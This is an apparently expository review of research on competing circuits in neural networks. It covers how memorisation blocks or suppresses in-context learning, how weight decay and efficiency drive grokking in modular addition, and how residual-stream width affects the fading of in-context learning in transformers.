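### How memorisation blocks in-context learning

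Both growth equations contain c₁, so ICL slows as the MLP memorises. The two circuits compete even though they share no weights and neither subtracts from the other's logit. An item that the MLP already answers correctly provides hardly any gradient for attention. Nguyen and Reddy describe the loss on such items as "explained away" by memorisation. The two-pathway model without weight decay showed the same coupling through the remaining error.

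To find out when this prevents ICL altogether, they add up the push over time:

I_K(t) = 2∫c₁ dt′, from 0 to t.

If the MLP learns nothing, I_K(t) equals t. If it memorises, I_K falls behind t and may level off at a final value I_K(∞), which they interpret as the time needed to memorise K items. ICL forms when I_K reaches t_ICL. If I_K(∞) is smaller than t_ICL, ICL never forms, and the network has a blocked circuit in the strict sense.

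For illustration, suppose c₁ falls exponentially as ½·e^(−t/T), so I_K(∞) = T. With t_ICL = 251, ICL forms at t = 289 if T is 1,000, at t = 541 if T is 300, and at t = 865 if T is 260. If T is 240, it never forms. Close to the threshold, slightly faster memorisation can prevent ICL entirely instead of moderately delaying it.

Random initial weights have the same effect, since t_ICL depends exponentially on β₀. With T = 260, a network that starts at β₀ = 0.1 needs I_K to reach 227 and acquires ICL at about t = 535. One that starts at β₀ = −0.1 needs 277, which I_K never reaches. This accounts for the split between random seeds near K = 10,000.

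The fast solution therefore depends on the number of items in the data. With few items, the model memorises quickly, which permanently blocks ICL. With many, it learns ICL quickly while memorisation develops more slowly.

### Limited speed and limited capacity

I_K(∞) also provides a test for whether a network is short of capacity. If it is, the MLP can't memorise everything, so c₁ levels off above zero, I_K grows without limit, and ICL always forms eventually. For instance, if the MLP had to guess on 10% of the items forever, c₁ could not fall below 0.05, and I_K would reach 251 within about 2,500 time units.

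In a rate-limited network, I_K(∞) is finite. The MLP could memorise the whole dataset, but above some number of items K_c, this takes longer than attention takes to acquire ICL. Nguyen and Reddy call this regime differential learning kinetics. At K_c, I_K(∞) equals t_ICL.

They applied the test by training the MLP alone on datasets of 500 to 50,000 items and measuring c₁. Throughout that range, c₁ fell fast enough for I_K(∞) to be finite, and the MLP memorised up to 10,000 items almost perfectly. The full network switches to ICL at about 10,000 items, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the switch.

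The test depends on how c₁ behaves very late in training, which a finite run shows only in part. If c₁ fell as slowly as 1/t, I_K would grow without limit even though the MLP eventually memorised everything. But the growth would be logarithmic, and adding 100 to I_K would require e^50 times as much training. In any realistic run, such a network would still be rate-limited.

The data can also make I_K diverge. In many natural datasets, an item's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank^α, so a few items are very common and most are rare. When α is 1 or less, the rare items dominate the loss and stay unmemorised, so attention continues to receive a gradient. Nguyen and Reddy connect this with earlier experiments in which skewed data favoured ICL.

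For items that are all equally common, their measurements followed a power law, I_K(∞) ∝ K^ν with ν ≈ 0.7. Ten times as many items take about five times as long to memorise. Setting I_K(∞) equal to t_ICL then predicts the threshold,

K_c ∝ N^(1/ν)·e^(−β₀/ν).

A longer context raises the threshold because the matching example starts with a smaller share of the attention, which delays ICL and gives the MLP time to memorise a larger dataset.

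Nguyen and Reddy measured ν because they knew of no theory that predicted it. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived a comparable law for a different task. Each document in that task consists of random words from one of D topics, and each topic is a set of probabilities for the V words in the vocabulary. A network can predict the next word from the word counts so far, which also works for new topics, or it can learn the D training topics and work out which one the document uses. For an ideal learner, the extra loss from not yet knowing the topics is about D(V − 1)/(2M) after M words of training data. With 512 topics and a 32-word vocabulary, this extra loss falls to 0.01 only after about 800,000 words.

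The amount of data needed to learn the counting rule does not depend on D, so with enough topics the model learns this rule first. Small transformers matched both scales without any fitted parameters. The result supports the idea that more varied data delay memorisation but not ICL. However, it concerns only how much data each solution requires and does not show whether the circuit behind the counting rule later weakens.

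### How in-context learning fades

Once ICL has formed, nearly all the attention goes to the match and the attention logit is simply w. With an L2 penalty of strength λ_w on w, the loss becomes approximately

c₃·e^(−w) + λ_w·w²/2, where c₃ = ⟨e^(−φ)⟩.

The factor c₃ is about 1 before the MLP has memorised anything and approaches zero as it memorises. Gradient descent gives

dw/dt = c₃·e^(−w) − λ_w·w.

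The first term is the push from the remaining error and the second is the pull of weight decay. Memorisation is now very slow, so w has time to reach the value where the two balance, which satisfies w·e^w = c₃/λ_w. The solution is w = W(c₃/λ_w), where the Lambert function W(x) is the number that gives x when multiplied by its own exponential.

The following table shows how the balance moves when λ_w = 0.001, assuming for simplicity that the MLP has the same logit φ = −log c₃ for every item. The last column shows what happens when the context gives an item the opposite of its memorised label.

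| c₃ | MLP logit φ | Attention logit w | Probability of the label in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.57 | 0.2% |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.09 | 0.01% |

The attention circuit is suppressed here by the MLP's memorisation and the decay on w together, and neither would be enough alone. Without memorisation, c₃ would stay at 1 and w would stay at 5.2 under the same decay. Without decay on w, the push c₃·e^(−w) would always be positive, so w would keep rising however well the MLP memorised.

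The network's answers switch before the suppression is complete. The two logits are equal at about 2.9, when c₃ is 0.054. By then attention's logit has fallen by 2.3 and the MLP's has risen by 2.9, so both suppression and the MLP's own growth contribute to the switch.

ICL can last a long time because it in turn slows memorisation. At w = 5.2, the factor e^(−w) reduces the error available to the MLP about 190-fold. Weight decay limits this effect by stopping w from rising further, which leaves some error for the MLP to learn from.

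Nguyen and Reddy conclude that ICL does not fade without decay on w. For the circuit's strength, this follows directly from the equation for w, but it is a little less certain for behaviour. A network that has memorised random labels produces confident but arbitrary logits on new items. If these grew larger than w, accuracy on the ICL test would fall while w remained intact, and the circuit would be outgrown. The equation does not rule this out, but it would probably be extremely slow, because both circuits would be learning from a vanishing error. Even with c₃ still at 1, raising w from 5 to 10 takes about 22,000 time units, compared with roughly 250 for ICL to form.

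### Tests on the full transformer

Nguyen and Reddy tested six predictions of the minimal model on the original one-layer transformer. The most demanding is that the threshold K_c should grow as the context length N to the power 1/0.7, or 1.43, since ν is about 0.7. They measured an exponent of 1.41 in the transformer. The value of ν came from MLPs trained alone, so they had not adjusted it to fit the transformer.

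The formula for t_ICL implies that the time to acquire ICL is proportional to the context length N. To test this, about 100 networks were trained for each context length, with new items generated at every training step so that memorisation could not interfere. The median time rose linearly with N, and also did so in a two-layer transformer. A few networks took much longer than the rest, as expected if t_ICL depends exponentially on the initial weights.

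To examine the split between seeds, they trained about 250 networks at K = 9,666, near the threshold. Most either acquired ICL fairly early or still lacked it when training stopped at around 450,000 steps, and few acquired it in between.

Another test removed the slight lean in the average label that normally starts ICL. Each input had exactly 50 context labels of +1 and 50 of −1, so a uniform average was always zero and did not move w in either direction. Under the model, the outcome should then depend on the starting values. If w and β both become positive, ICL forms. If both become negative, attention avoids the matching item and averages the other 99 labels, which lean slightly towards the wrong answer, and the negative w reverses their sign. This reduces the loss slightly but does not lead to ICL. As predicted, far fewer networks acquired ICL, the threshold K_c rose greatly, and some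 runs got stuck at poor intermediate solutions.

The last prediction relates the losses on the ICL and IWL tests. While ICL is strong, its loss is about e^(−w). On the IWL test the context contains no match, so attention picks whichever item happens to be most similar to the target. The label of that item is wrong half of the time, at a cost of about w, and the average loss is w/2. This gives

L_IWL ≈ −½·log L_ICL.

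After ICL has faded, the MLP is right on training items but produces arbitrary outputs on new ones. The same argument then gives L_ICL ≈ −½·log L_IWL. Runs in which ICL faded followed both curves closely.

This agreement is good evidence that one confident circuit replaces another, but it can't show whether the first was suppressed or outgrown. Suppose attention's logit has faded to 0 and the MLP's is 7. The ICL loss is then 3.5 and the IWL loss is 0.0009. If attention instead kept a logit of 5 and the MLP's reached 12, the losses would be 3.5 and 0.0005, which fit the predicted curve almost as well. The result depends mainly on the gap between the logits, as in the conflict tests described earlier.

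In a further experiment that is more informative about suppression, Nguyen and Reddy varied the weight decay on the transformer's attention layer and recorded when ICL accuracy fell to 90% after reaching 99%. Stronger decay made this drop happen sooner. ICL did not fade during the run under very weak decay and never formed under very strong decay.

### Where the account may not apply

The explanation of fading depends on unequal weight decay. Nguyen and Reddy set the decay to 10⁻³ on w and β but left it at 10⁻¹⁰ on the MLP, so that the minimal model would reproduce fading in a reasonable time. Their choice of decay gives memorisation its long-run advantage here, whereas in the two-pathway model both pathways had the same decay and the more efficient one survived. The minimal model shows how a penalty on one circuit lets a slower one replace it, but it doesn't explain why memorisation would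 win if the penalty were equal.

Uniform decay can have the opposite effect. In the twelve-layer transformer that Singh and colleagues studied in 2023, ICL faded without decay, and uniform decay preserved it. Nguyen and Reddy call these observations puzzling and suggest that the effects of decay on different circuits are hard to separate in larger networks. For example, attention's output may pass through the MLP, so decay on the MLP could slow both ICL and memorisation.

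That would also violate the assumption of independent circuits, as do the shared second-layer heads that Singh and colleagues found in 2025. Generalising before memorising is, on its own, weak evidence for two separate circuits, since Turnbull and Simon's fixed-feature models did the same. The scaling exponent and the split between seeds are more specific evidence for Nguyen and Reddy's model.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) makes the related criticism that the analysis assumes competition instead of explaining where it comes from. This is only partly right, because competition for the remaining error follows mathematically if two circuits add their logits and train on the same loss. The analysis does, however, assume that the network contains two such circuits.

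Nguyen and Reddy also limit their conclusion about capacity to the network they tested. In a later paper from the same group, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found that a two-layer network had one threshold due to learning speed, and they found evidence of another due to capacity.

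## Competition for weight norm in modular addition

In Nguyen and Reddy's model, attention faded because it had much stronger weight decay than the MLP. Most grokking experiments apply the same decay to every weight, so some other difference between the circuits must determine which one shrinks. In 2023, Varma and colleagues proposed that this difference is efficiency. A memorising circuit needs more weight norm than a general rule to produce the same logit, so weight decay penalises it more. Later work supports much of this account but disputes whether grokking needs weight decay at all.

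### Two ways to add modulo 113

The standard task is addition modulo 113. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 112 and must give the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. It trains on some of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. Varma et al. and Nanda et al. both used a one-layer transformer and AdamW, a version of the Adam optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

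The fast solution stores an answer for each training pair. On unseen pairs its output is arbitrary, and usually wrong. The slow solution, which Nanda and colleagues worked out from the trained weights, treats numbers as angles. For a few whole numbers k it sets ω_k = 2πk/113, represents a and b by the sines and cosines of ω_k·a and ω_k·b, and combines these with the usual trigonometric identities. The logit of a possible answer c is then proportional to

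Σ_k cos(ω_k(a + b − c)).

Every cosine equals 1 at the correct answer. At a wrong answer, cosines of different frequencies partly cancel, so their sum is smaller. The network studied most closely used the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These five frequencies work for all 12,769 pairs, whereas a memorising circuit must store more information for each new training pair.

### How norm moves from one circuit to the other

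The more efficient rule takes over from memorisation as in the two-pathway model with weight decay. Cross-entropy pushes the logits up while decay shrinks the weights. The memorising circuit grows first, but the circuit for the rule can keep growing at an error too small to sustain memorisation. Each circuit responds separately to the same error and the same decay, so one circuit's norm falls as the other's rises without any direct transfer between them.

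Varma and colleagues conclude that grokking needs both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit that is more efficient but slower to learn. The generalising circuit ends up stronger because it is more efficient, and the delay occurs because it is learned more slowly.

### Theorem D.4: exclusion or coexistence

This argument doesn't establish whether the inefficient circuit disappears or only weakens. Theorem D.4, in the paper's appendix, gives conditions for each outcome.

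The theorem assumes that all circuits produce identical logits on the training data and that training can only scale each circuit up or down. Circuit i has norm P_i at a standard output size, so a lower P_i means a more efficient circuit. Scaling its output by w_i changes its norm to w_i^(1/κ)·P_i. The exponent comes from networks of κ layers with ReLU units and no bias terms, in which multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. With an L2 penalty, the full objective is

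L_train(Σ w_i) + (α/2) Σ (w_i^(1/κ)·P_i)².

The training loss depends only on the total of the w_i, because the circuits are interchangeable on the training data. The penalty alone therefore decides how to divide that total. Making circuit i slightly stronger raises the penalty at the rate

(α/κ)·P_i²·w_i^((2−κ)/κ).

If κ is below 2, this marginal penalty starts at zero and rises with w_i. A weak circuit therefore adds almost no penalty, so every circuit keeps some strength. The best division of strength makes the marginal penalties equal, which gives w_i ∝ P_i^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

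If κ is above 2, the stronger a circuit is, the less squared weight norm it needs for each further unit of strength. Adding to the strongest circuit then requires the least norm, and at the minimum the most efficient circuit supplies all the strength. At κ = 2, each unit of strength in a given circuit requires the same squared norm, and the most efficient circuit again supplies all the strength. The two-pathway model solved by hand has κ = 2 because each pathway multiplies two weights.

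Suppose that the rule has P = 1 and the memorising circuit has P = 2:

| κ | Strength of the rule compared with memorisation | Memorisation's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 8 to 1 | 11% |
| 1.5 | 64 to 1 | 1.5% |
| 1.8 | about 260,000 to 1 | 0.0004% |
| 2 or more | no memorisation left | 0 |

The formula doesn't contain α. Stronger decay lowers the total but leaves the ratio unchanged.

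The theorem describes the lowest point of the objective, which training may not reach. When κ is above 2, the weight norm penalty rises very steeply as a circuit's strength increases from zero, so an efficient circuit that has barely formed may be unable to grow. Pathways of three or more weights had the same problem.

The right κ for a real transformer is also unclear. Its MLP route alone multiplies at least four weight matrices, which suggests a κ of about 4 and complete exclusion. But a trained network doesn't scale whole circuits, and the rule may separate the right answer from the wrong ones better for some pairs than for others. Memorised answers could then remain useful for particular pairs. Varma and colleagues leave the question of exclusion or coexistence to experiment.

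### A simulation with two controls

Their simulation with lookup tables uses κ = 1.2, P = 1 for the slow table, P = 2 for the fast one and α = 0.005. Each table's strength is the product of two trainable numbers, as in the two-pathway model. One starts at 0 for both tables. The other starts at 1 for the fast table and 0.005 for the slow one, which gives the fast table a head start.

With these values, the fast table alone would settle at a strength of about 7.4. When the slow table is also present, the objective is lowest with the slow table at 7.8 and the fast one at 1.0. The total norm drops from 10.6 to 5.9, even though the combined logit on the training data is higher. The fast table is suppressed by the definitions used here, but it doesn't disappear.

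In one control, the slow table had a P of 4 and never took over. By the theorem, it still has an eighth of the fast table's strength at the minimum, which is too little to change any answers. The other control kept the slow table's efficiency advantage but started both tables with the same values. The efficient table was then at least as strong as the other throughout, test loss fell along with training loss, and there was no grokking.

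The simulation shows that the proposed ingredients are sufficient, but it can't show that they drive grokking in a transformer, because the tables are fixed in advance and their norms follow an assumed formula.

### Why memorisation becomes less efficient with more data

The theorem doesn't explain why the rule should be the more efficient circuit. Varma and colleagues derive this from the size of the training set. A general rule already predicts new training examples correctly, so it can handle any amount of data with the same weights, but a memorising circuit almost always needs extra norm to fit each new example. Memorisation should therefore lose efficiency as the dataset grows, and the two circuits should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, D_crit.

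The experiments compared the weight norms of networks that contained only one kind of circuit and produced similar logits. Random labels forced some networks to memorise. Networks that used the addition rule came from training on large datasets and keeping those with more than 95% of their logit norm in the expected cosine patterns. The experiments varied dataset size, decay strength and random seed. The weight norm needed for memorisation rose with dataset size, while the norm needed for the rule did not. Results varied a lot between seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed less weight norm than some networks that used the rule.

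More data also slows memorisation, which can remove the delay before generalisation. Nanda and colleagues saw immediate generalisation when they trained on at least 60% of the pairs modulo 113, or on 30% of the pairs modulo 401. For modular division, Song and Ye extrapolated from their measured learning times that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. At the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried showed a delay in all ten runs. In these cases the network may never have a dominant memorising circuit to suppress.

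### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

If efficiency decides which solution wins, shrinking the dataset should be able to reverse grokking. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until they had learned the rule, then continued training on a subset. When the subset was small enough, test accuracy collapsed while training accuracy stayed at 100%, an effect they call ungrokking.

Ungrokking is strong evidence for the efficiency account because learning speed can't explain it. The network had already learned the rule, which gave the correct answer for every remaining example. Most cases of forgetting in networks involve new training examples, but this experiment added none. With so few pairs left, memorising them now required less weight norm than maintaining the rule.

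The change from high to low test accuracy was sharp and happened at the same dataset size for every decay strength α tested, as expected if α does not affect the ratio of the two circuits. The same held for most of the other modular arithmetic and symmetry-group tasks tested.

One older result appears to conflict with a critical dataset size that doesn't depend on weight decay. Nanda and colleagues trained a network on 30% of the pairs modulo 53, about 840 examples, and it generalised with decay 5 but never with decay 1. They suggested that memorising so few pairs takes little weight norm, so stronger decay is needed to favour the rule. However, the run with decay 1 may have been too short, since weaker decay makes the takeover slower.

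Near the critical size, neither circuit has much of an advantage. To look for mixtures of the two, Varma and colleagues trained 200 new networks, ten for each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050. At least six clearly showed semi-grokking, a delayed rise to middling test accuracy, which was 83% in one example. Others stayed at an intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalising fully. In a run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy stayed near 55% for about ten million epochs, then reached 100% as the weight norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the rule.

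These mixtures are evidence for coexistence rather than strict exclusion, though they appeared in only six of 200 runs and some might have changed with more training. In separate runs that started from the rule, as dataset size changed, the ratio between the two circuits' logits varied smoothly over six orders of magnitude. Under the theorem, that range would require a thousandfold change in relative efficiency if κ were 1, but only about a twofold change if κ were 1.8. So the competition may be close to exclusion without reaching it.

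The starting point also affected test accuracy. Networks that started from the rule ended at about 70% with 800 to 1,000 examples, whereas newly initialised networks needed about 2,000. On small datasets, the networks that started from the rule also reached a lower training loss, so the others had not found the best available solution. Varma and colleagues therefore call a single critical size an oversimplification.

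### Outgrown first, then suppressed

The dataset experiments compare end states. To see what happens to the memorising circuit during training, Varma and colleagues took one randomly chosen run and split the logit of the correct answer into two parts. They counted the part that matched the rule's cosine patterns as generalisation and the rest as memorisation.

| Step | State of the network |
|---|---|
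| 200 | Training accuracy is perfect and the weight norm is at its maximum |
| 1,500 | The generalising logit is ahead of the memorising logit |
| 3,500 | Test loss starts to fall |
| 4,000 | The memorising logit is close to zero |
| 6,000 | The network generalises well |

From step 200 to step 1,500, the logits of the memorising circuit and the rule both rose while the total weight norm fell. The memorising circuit was still getting stronger when the rule overtook it, so at that point it had only been outgrown. It was suppressed over the next 2,500 steps, as its logit fell almost to zero. Test loss did not start to improve until 2,000 steps after the rule had overtaken the circuit.

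These measurements have known flaws. Both circuits support the correct answer on training pairs, so the cosine patterns can include some of the memorising circuit's output. That would make the rule look stronger than it is and could put the overtaking point too early. The measure also ignores the logits of wrong answers, even though the loss depends only on differences between logits.

Nanda and colleagues used a different method in a slower run and divided training into three phases:

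- **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss falls and test loss stays high.
- **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** The rule develops, but training and test loss barely change.
- **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Test loss drops suddenly and the weight norm falls sharply.

Excluded loss, the training loss after removing the rule's five frequencies, is the most useful measure here. It rose throughout circuit formation, so what remained without the rule was getting worse at answering the training pairs. If the rule had simply grown on top of an intact memorising circuit, excluded loss would have stayed low. Suppression was well under way before test loss changed. Excluded loss levelled off during cleanup.

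Cleanup therefore seems to remove the logits that a memorising circuit produces for unseen pairs, where they support wrong answers, rather than the ability to answer training pairs. In Varma and colleagues' run, test loss kept falling after the memorising logit had reached about zero, which they attribute to the removal of these stray logits. *A Toy Model of Universality* describes them as noise that hampers the general algorithm until that algorithm is strong enough to compete.

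Suppression also requires that the rival circuit caused the memorising circuit to decline. Two comparisons support this, since the memorising circuit declined only when the network had both weight decay and a rule to learn. Networks trained on random labels have no rule to learn, and they keep their memorising circuits under ordinary weight decay. When Nanda and colleagues removed weight decay but kept the real labels, excluded loss did not rise and the network did not learn the rule.

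### Does test accuracy require suppression?

Outgrowing the fast solution can be enough to change a network's answers, as in the earlier example with logits. In the simulation, the slow table supports the right answer on a test example and the fast table supports a wrong one. The two rows below show what suppression adds. The first is the minimum of the objective, and the second is a hypothetical network in which the slow table is just as strong but the fast table has kept the 7.4 it had alone.

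| Fast table | Slow table | Test accuracy | Probability of the right answer | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.8 | 100% | 96% | 0.04 |
| 7.4 | 7.8 | 100% | 59% | 0.53 |

Outgrowing memorisation is enough for the rule to give accurate answers, but a low test loss requires either suppressing memorisation or a much larger lead. In a real network, the rule must raise the correct logit above the largest of 112 wrong ones. If memorisation adds random noise to each wrong logit, the largest will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the rule needs more than a slight advantage. This could also help explain why test loss took another 2,000 steps to improve after the rule overtook memorisation.

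But the hypothetical row can't last under weight decay. On training pairs the two tables would add up to a logit of about 15.2, leaving a push of only 0.00003. The slow table needs a push of about 0.016 to hold its strength against decay, and the fast table needs about four times as much, so both would shrink, the fast one faster. If the fast table stays in balance with the remaining error, the two are equally strong when each is at about 3.9. By the time the answers on test examples change, the fast table has already lost nearly half its original strength. A shared penalty makes it very hard for the rule to take over without suppression, even though accuracy doesn't logically require it.

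Suppression doesn't have to be complete either. In the trained network of Nanda and colleagues, deleting everything except the rule's frequencies from the logits reduced the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁸. Some interference had therefore remained after training, but it was far too weak to change the answers.

### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious objection is that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, as Power and colleagues observed when they first described it. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation, but they argue that the explanation is incomplete, not wrong, because gradient descent may itself favour efficient solutions. The speed of the takeover would then depend on both this implicit effect and weight decay. That would explain why grokking slows down as weight decay gets weaker but can still happen without it.

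This reply has a mathematical basis. The margin of an example is the gap between the correct logit and the wrong ones. For networks in which scaling all weights by c scales the output by c^L, Lyu and Li proved that training past perfect accuracy increases the smallest margin relative to the weight norm raised to the power L. An efficient circuit is essentially one that produces a large margin for a given norm. But this result doesn't limit the norm itself. If memorisation kept contributing 10 to the correct logit while the rule's contribution grew from 10 to 100, memorisation's share would fall from 50% to 9% without memorisation becoming any weaker. An implicit preference for large margins can therefore explain how the fast circuit is outgrown, but not why it should be suppressed.

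Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, explain why grokking often fails without weight decay. After a network has fitted its training data, the easiest way to lower the loss is to scale up its logits, which doesn't change its answers. They found that updates increasingly pointed in this direction, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers.

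Eventually the logits grow too large for the precision of the computer's arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves exactly 1. Once the correct logit leads by about 17, the wrong answers disappear from the sum in the softmax and the calculated loss is exactly zero. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The correct answer then supplies no gradient, which is an extreme case of the slow circuit being blocked.

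The explanation was tested on networks trained without regularisation at different levels of precision. Generalisation stopped when softmax collapse began, and it got further with 64-bit than with 32-bit arithmetic. Artificially setting the correct answer's gradient to zero stopped generalisation in much the same way.

They also replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows only linearly for positive logits. With this replacement, called StableMax, networks grokked without weight decay while their weight norm increased substantially, so generalisation does not require a falling norm. But StableMax also leaves a much larger gradient to learn from, which considerably helps any circuit that is still small. With two possible answers, and logits of 10 for the correct one and 0 for the other, the gradient on the correct logit is about 0.0076 in magnitude, compared with 0.000045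 under softmax.

Another of their methods, ⊥Grad, removes the part of the gradient g that lies along the current weights θ:

g⊥ = g − (θ·g / θ·θ)·θ.

With this change, a transformer reached 100% test accuracy on subtraction modulo 113 within 400 iterations, without the initial period of overfitting. Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay works mainly by preventing runaway scaling and numerical errors. The result also fits the efficiency account. Steps at right angles to the weights hardly change the norm, so the network can lower its loss only by getting better logits from its existing norm.

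*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) corrected the rounding error without changing the loss function. On the task a² + b² modulo 97 with no weight decay, test accuracy rose to 61% with both the standard and corrected versions. It then fell to 23% with the standard version, which had hit the precision limit, and continued to 85% with the corrected one. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, the corrected version grokked faster in all five runs. So a network can largely generalise with ordinary cross-entropy and no decay, but decay still has an effect when the arithmetic is accurate.

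Barron and colleagues also found that the balance between loss and decay differs under AdamW. The optimiser divides each gradient by its recent size plus a small constant ε, so the step stays large until the gradient is smaller than ε. With decay, the margin levelled off near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, while without decay it kept rising. This supports the idea that decay caps the combined logit, but the level of the cap depends mainly on ε.

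None of these experiments measured the strength of the memorising circuit separately. They show that the network's answers can change without weight decay, which could happen through outgrowing alone.

In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi argue that their results refute the link between grokking and weight decay, because their networks generalised with no decay and a rising weight norm. But those networks learned from the output probabilities of another network that had already grokked a related task. Without this teacher, networks trained on 30% of the data with no decay did not generalise within 15,000 iterations. The teacher may have guided the networks towards the rule, as decay normally does.

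### Which norm, and how much of it

The shared resource need not be the L2 norm. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained an MLP on addition modulo 97, penalising either the sum of the absolute weights (the L1 norm) or the sum of the singular values of the weight matrices (the nuclear norm). Both penalties produced grokking. With the L1 penalty, the L2 norm grew even as the network generalised.

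Efficiency should therefore be measured in whatever quantity the penalty limits. In Theorem D.4, the threshold for exclusion falls from κ = 2 to κ = 1 for an L1 penalty, so an inefficient circuit should be even less likely to survive. But the choice of penalty can also hinder the cosine rule itself. Nanda and colleagues never saw grokking with L1 penalties in their transformer, although it did occur with some levels of dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. They suspect that L1 penalties discourage the spread-out computation that the rule needs.

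Notsawo and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the delay before generalisation is proportional to 1/(learning rate × penalty strength). Measurements in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) roughly match this. A network learning modular addition and multiplication together took about 13,000 steps to grok addition with weight decay 1.0 and about 98,000 with weight decay 0.1, and it never grokked with zero weight decay.

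Too much weight decay prevents learning. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a network with 12,000 weights grokked addition modulo 10 in 20% of runs without decay, in 90% with decay 0.1, and in none with decay 1.0. The hand-solved model behaves similarly, since a pathway can't form if decay shrinks its weights faster than the initial error makes them grow.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports that the total weight norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation in all 14 runs with a real delay between the two, with a median ratio of 0.42. The norm at memorisation did not predict when a network would grok, but networks whose norm shrank faster tended to grok earlier. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks trained with the same settings grokked at nearly the same total norm. That norm ranged from about 49 with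 weight decay 3 to 63 with weight decay 0.3, so there is no universal threshold.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) compares saved copies of networks from different points in training and finds pairs with almost the same total norm but very different test accuracy. This contradicts the idea that total norm alone controls grokking. The efficiency account allows for such pairs, because the same total can come mostly from the memorising circuit in one network and mostly from the circuit that computes the rule in another.

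## Competition for width in a twelve-layer transformer

Weight norm cannot be the shared resource in every case. Singh and colleagues (2023) found that ICL faded in transformers trained without weight decay, and that adding decay preserved it. They suggested that ICL and IWL compete for width, the number of dimensions in the residual stream.

### A task with two solutions

The images came from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The standard version of the task used 1,600 characters with 20 drawings of each. Each input had eight labelled drawings followed by an unlabelled one, the query. Three of the eight showed the query's character, and three showed a second character so that the most frequent label was not always right. The remaining two each showed a different character. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so both copying and recall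 gave the right answer.

In the ICL test, the context contained four drawings of each of two characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random. Only those two answers counted, so chance was 50%. In the IWL test, the query's character did not appear in the context.

The standard model had 12 layers and a width of 64. A small image network, trained along with it, turned each drawing into a vector. Most runs lasted 50 million steps of 32 sequences each, with two random seeds per setting. A run of that length used about 1.6 billion of some 10²⁷ possible sequences, so sequences practically never repeated.

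ICL accuracy peaked and then gradually disappeared, while IWL accuracy rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. An earlier experiment with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so ICL had looked permanent. ICL also disappeared when Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with word vectors from the LLaMA language models. IWL accuracy stayed low throughout, partly because the final strategy still used the labels in the context, as later work on a smaller network confirmed.

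The ICL test is better evidence of suppression than a test in which the two strategies compete directly, because it compares only the logits of 0 and 1. If the query's memorised label is 23, the strength of IWL's support for 23 doesn't affect the score. An outgrown ICL circuit would still choose correctly between 0 and 1, unless IWL also added large arbitrary amounts to those two logits. If ICL added 5 to the correct logit, those amounts would need a standard deviation of about 14 to bring accuracy down to 60%. A fall towards chance therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the ICL circuit itself got weaker.

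Singh and colleagues also ran a conflict test with swapped labels, like the Flip evaluator. With 12,800 characters and a fixed image network, accuracy on this test was clearly declining while accuracy on the ordinary ICL test was not. This would fit a circuit that is outgrown first and suppressed later, like the memorising circuit in modular addition. But accuracy can stay near 100% while a circuit weakens considerably, so ICL may already have been losing strength.

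### Widening the residual stream

A residual stream with a width of 64 has at most 64 mutually perpendicular directions. A network that stores information about 1,600 characters has to use overlapping directions, so a layer that reads along one direction also picks up part of what lies along others. For random directions, the typical overlap is 1/√d at width d, which is 0.125 for a width of 64 and 0.063 for 256. As IWL writes more into the stream, interference with ICL may increase.

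If competition for width causes ICL to fade, wider networks should retain it better. In wider networks, ICL did peak higher and decline more gradually. Depth had no consistent effect. ICL peaked lower in an 18-layer network than in the 12-layer one, and it declined at a similar rate at all depths. Extra layers add weights but write into the same 64 dimensions, so this comparison suggests that width matters here rather than overall size.

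Wider networks might keep ICL longer simply because they are better at ICL. To test this, Singh and colleagues trained networks of different widths on data that only ICL could solve, and others on data that only IWL could solve. Greater width consistently helped IWL but not ICL. They concluded that wider networks keep ICL longer because the two circuits interfere less.

The controls also count against an explanation based only on learning speed. If width sped up IWL without helping ICL, competition for the remaining error would be stronger in a wide network. IWL would remove the error sooner, and ICL would peak lower and fade earlier. The opposite happened, so width must have relieved some constraint.

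It is less certain what the wider embedding relieved. Changing the embedding size also changes the vectors that attention compares, and ICL depends on those comparisons to recognise two different drawings of the same character. Singh and colleagues suggested that ICL loses in the long run because soft attention never puts all its weight on the matching drawings. A wider network might match more sharply and so benefit less from memorising.

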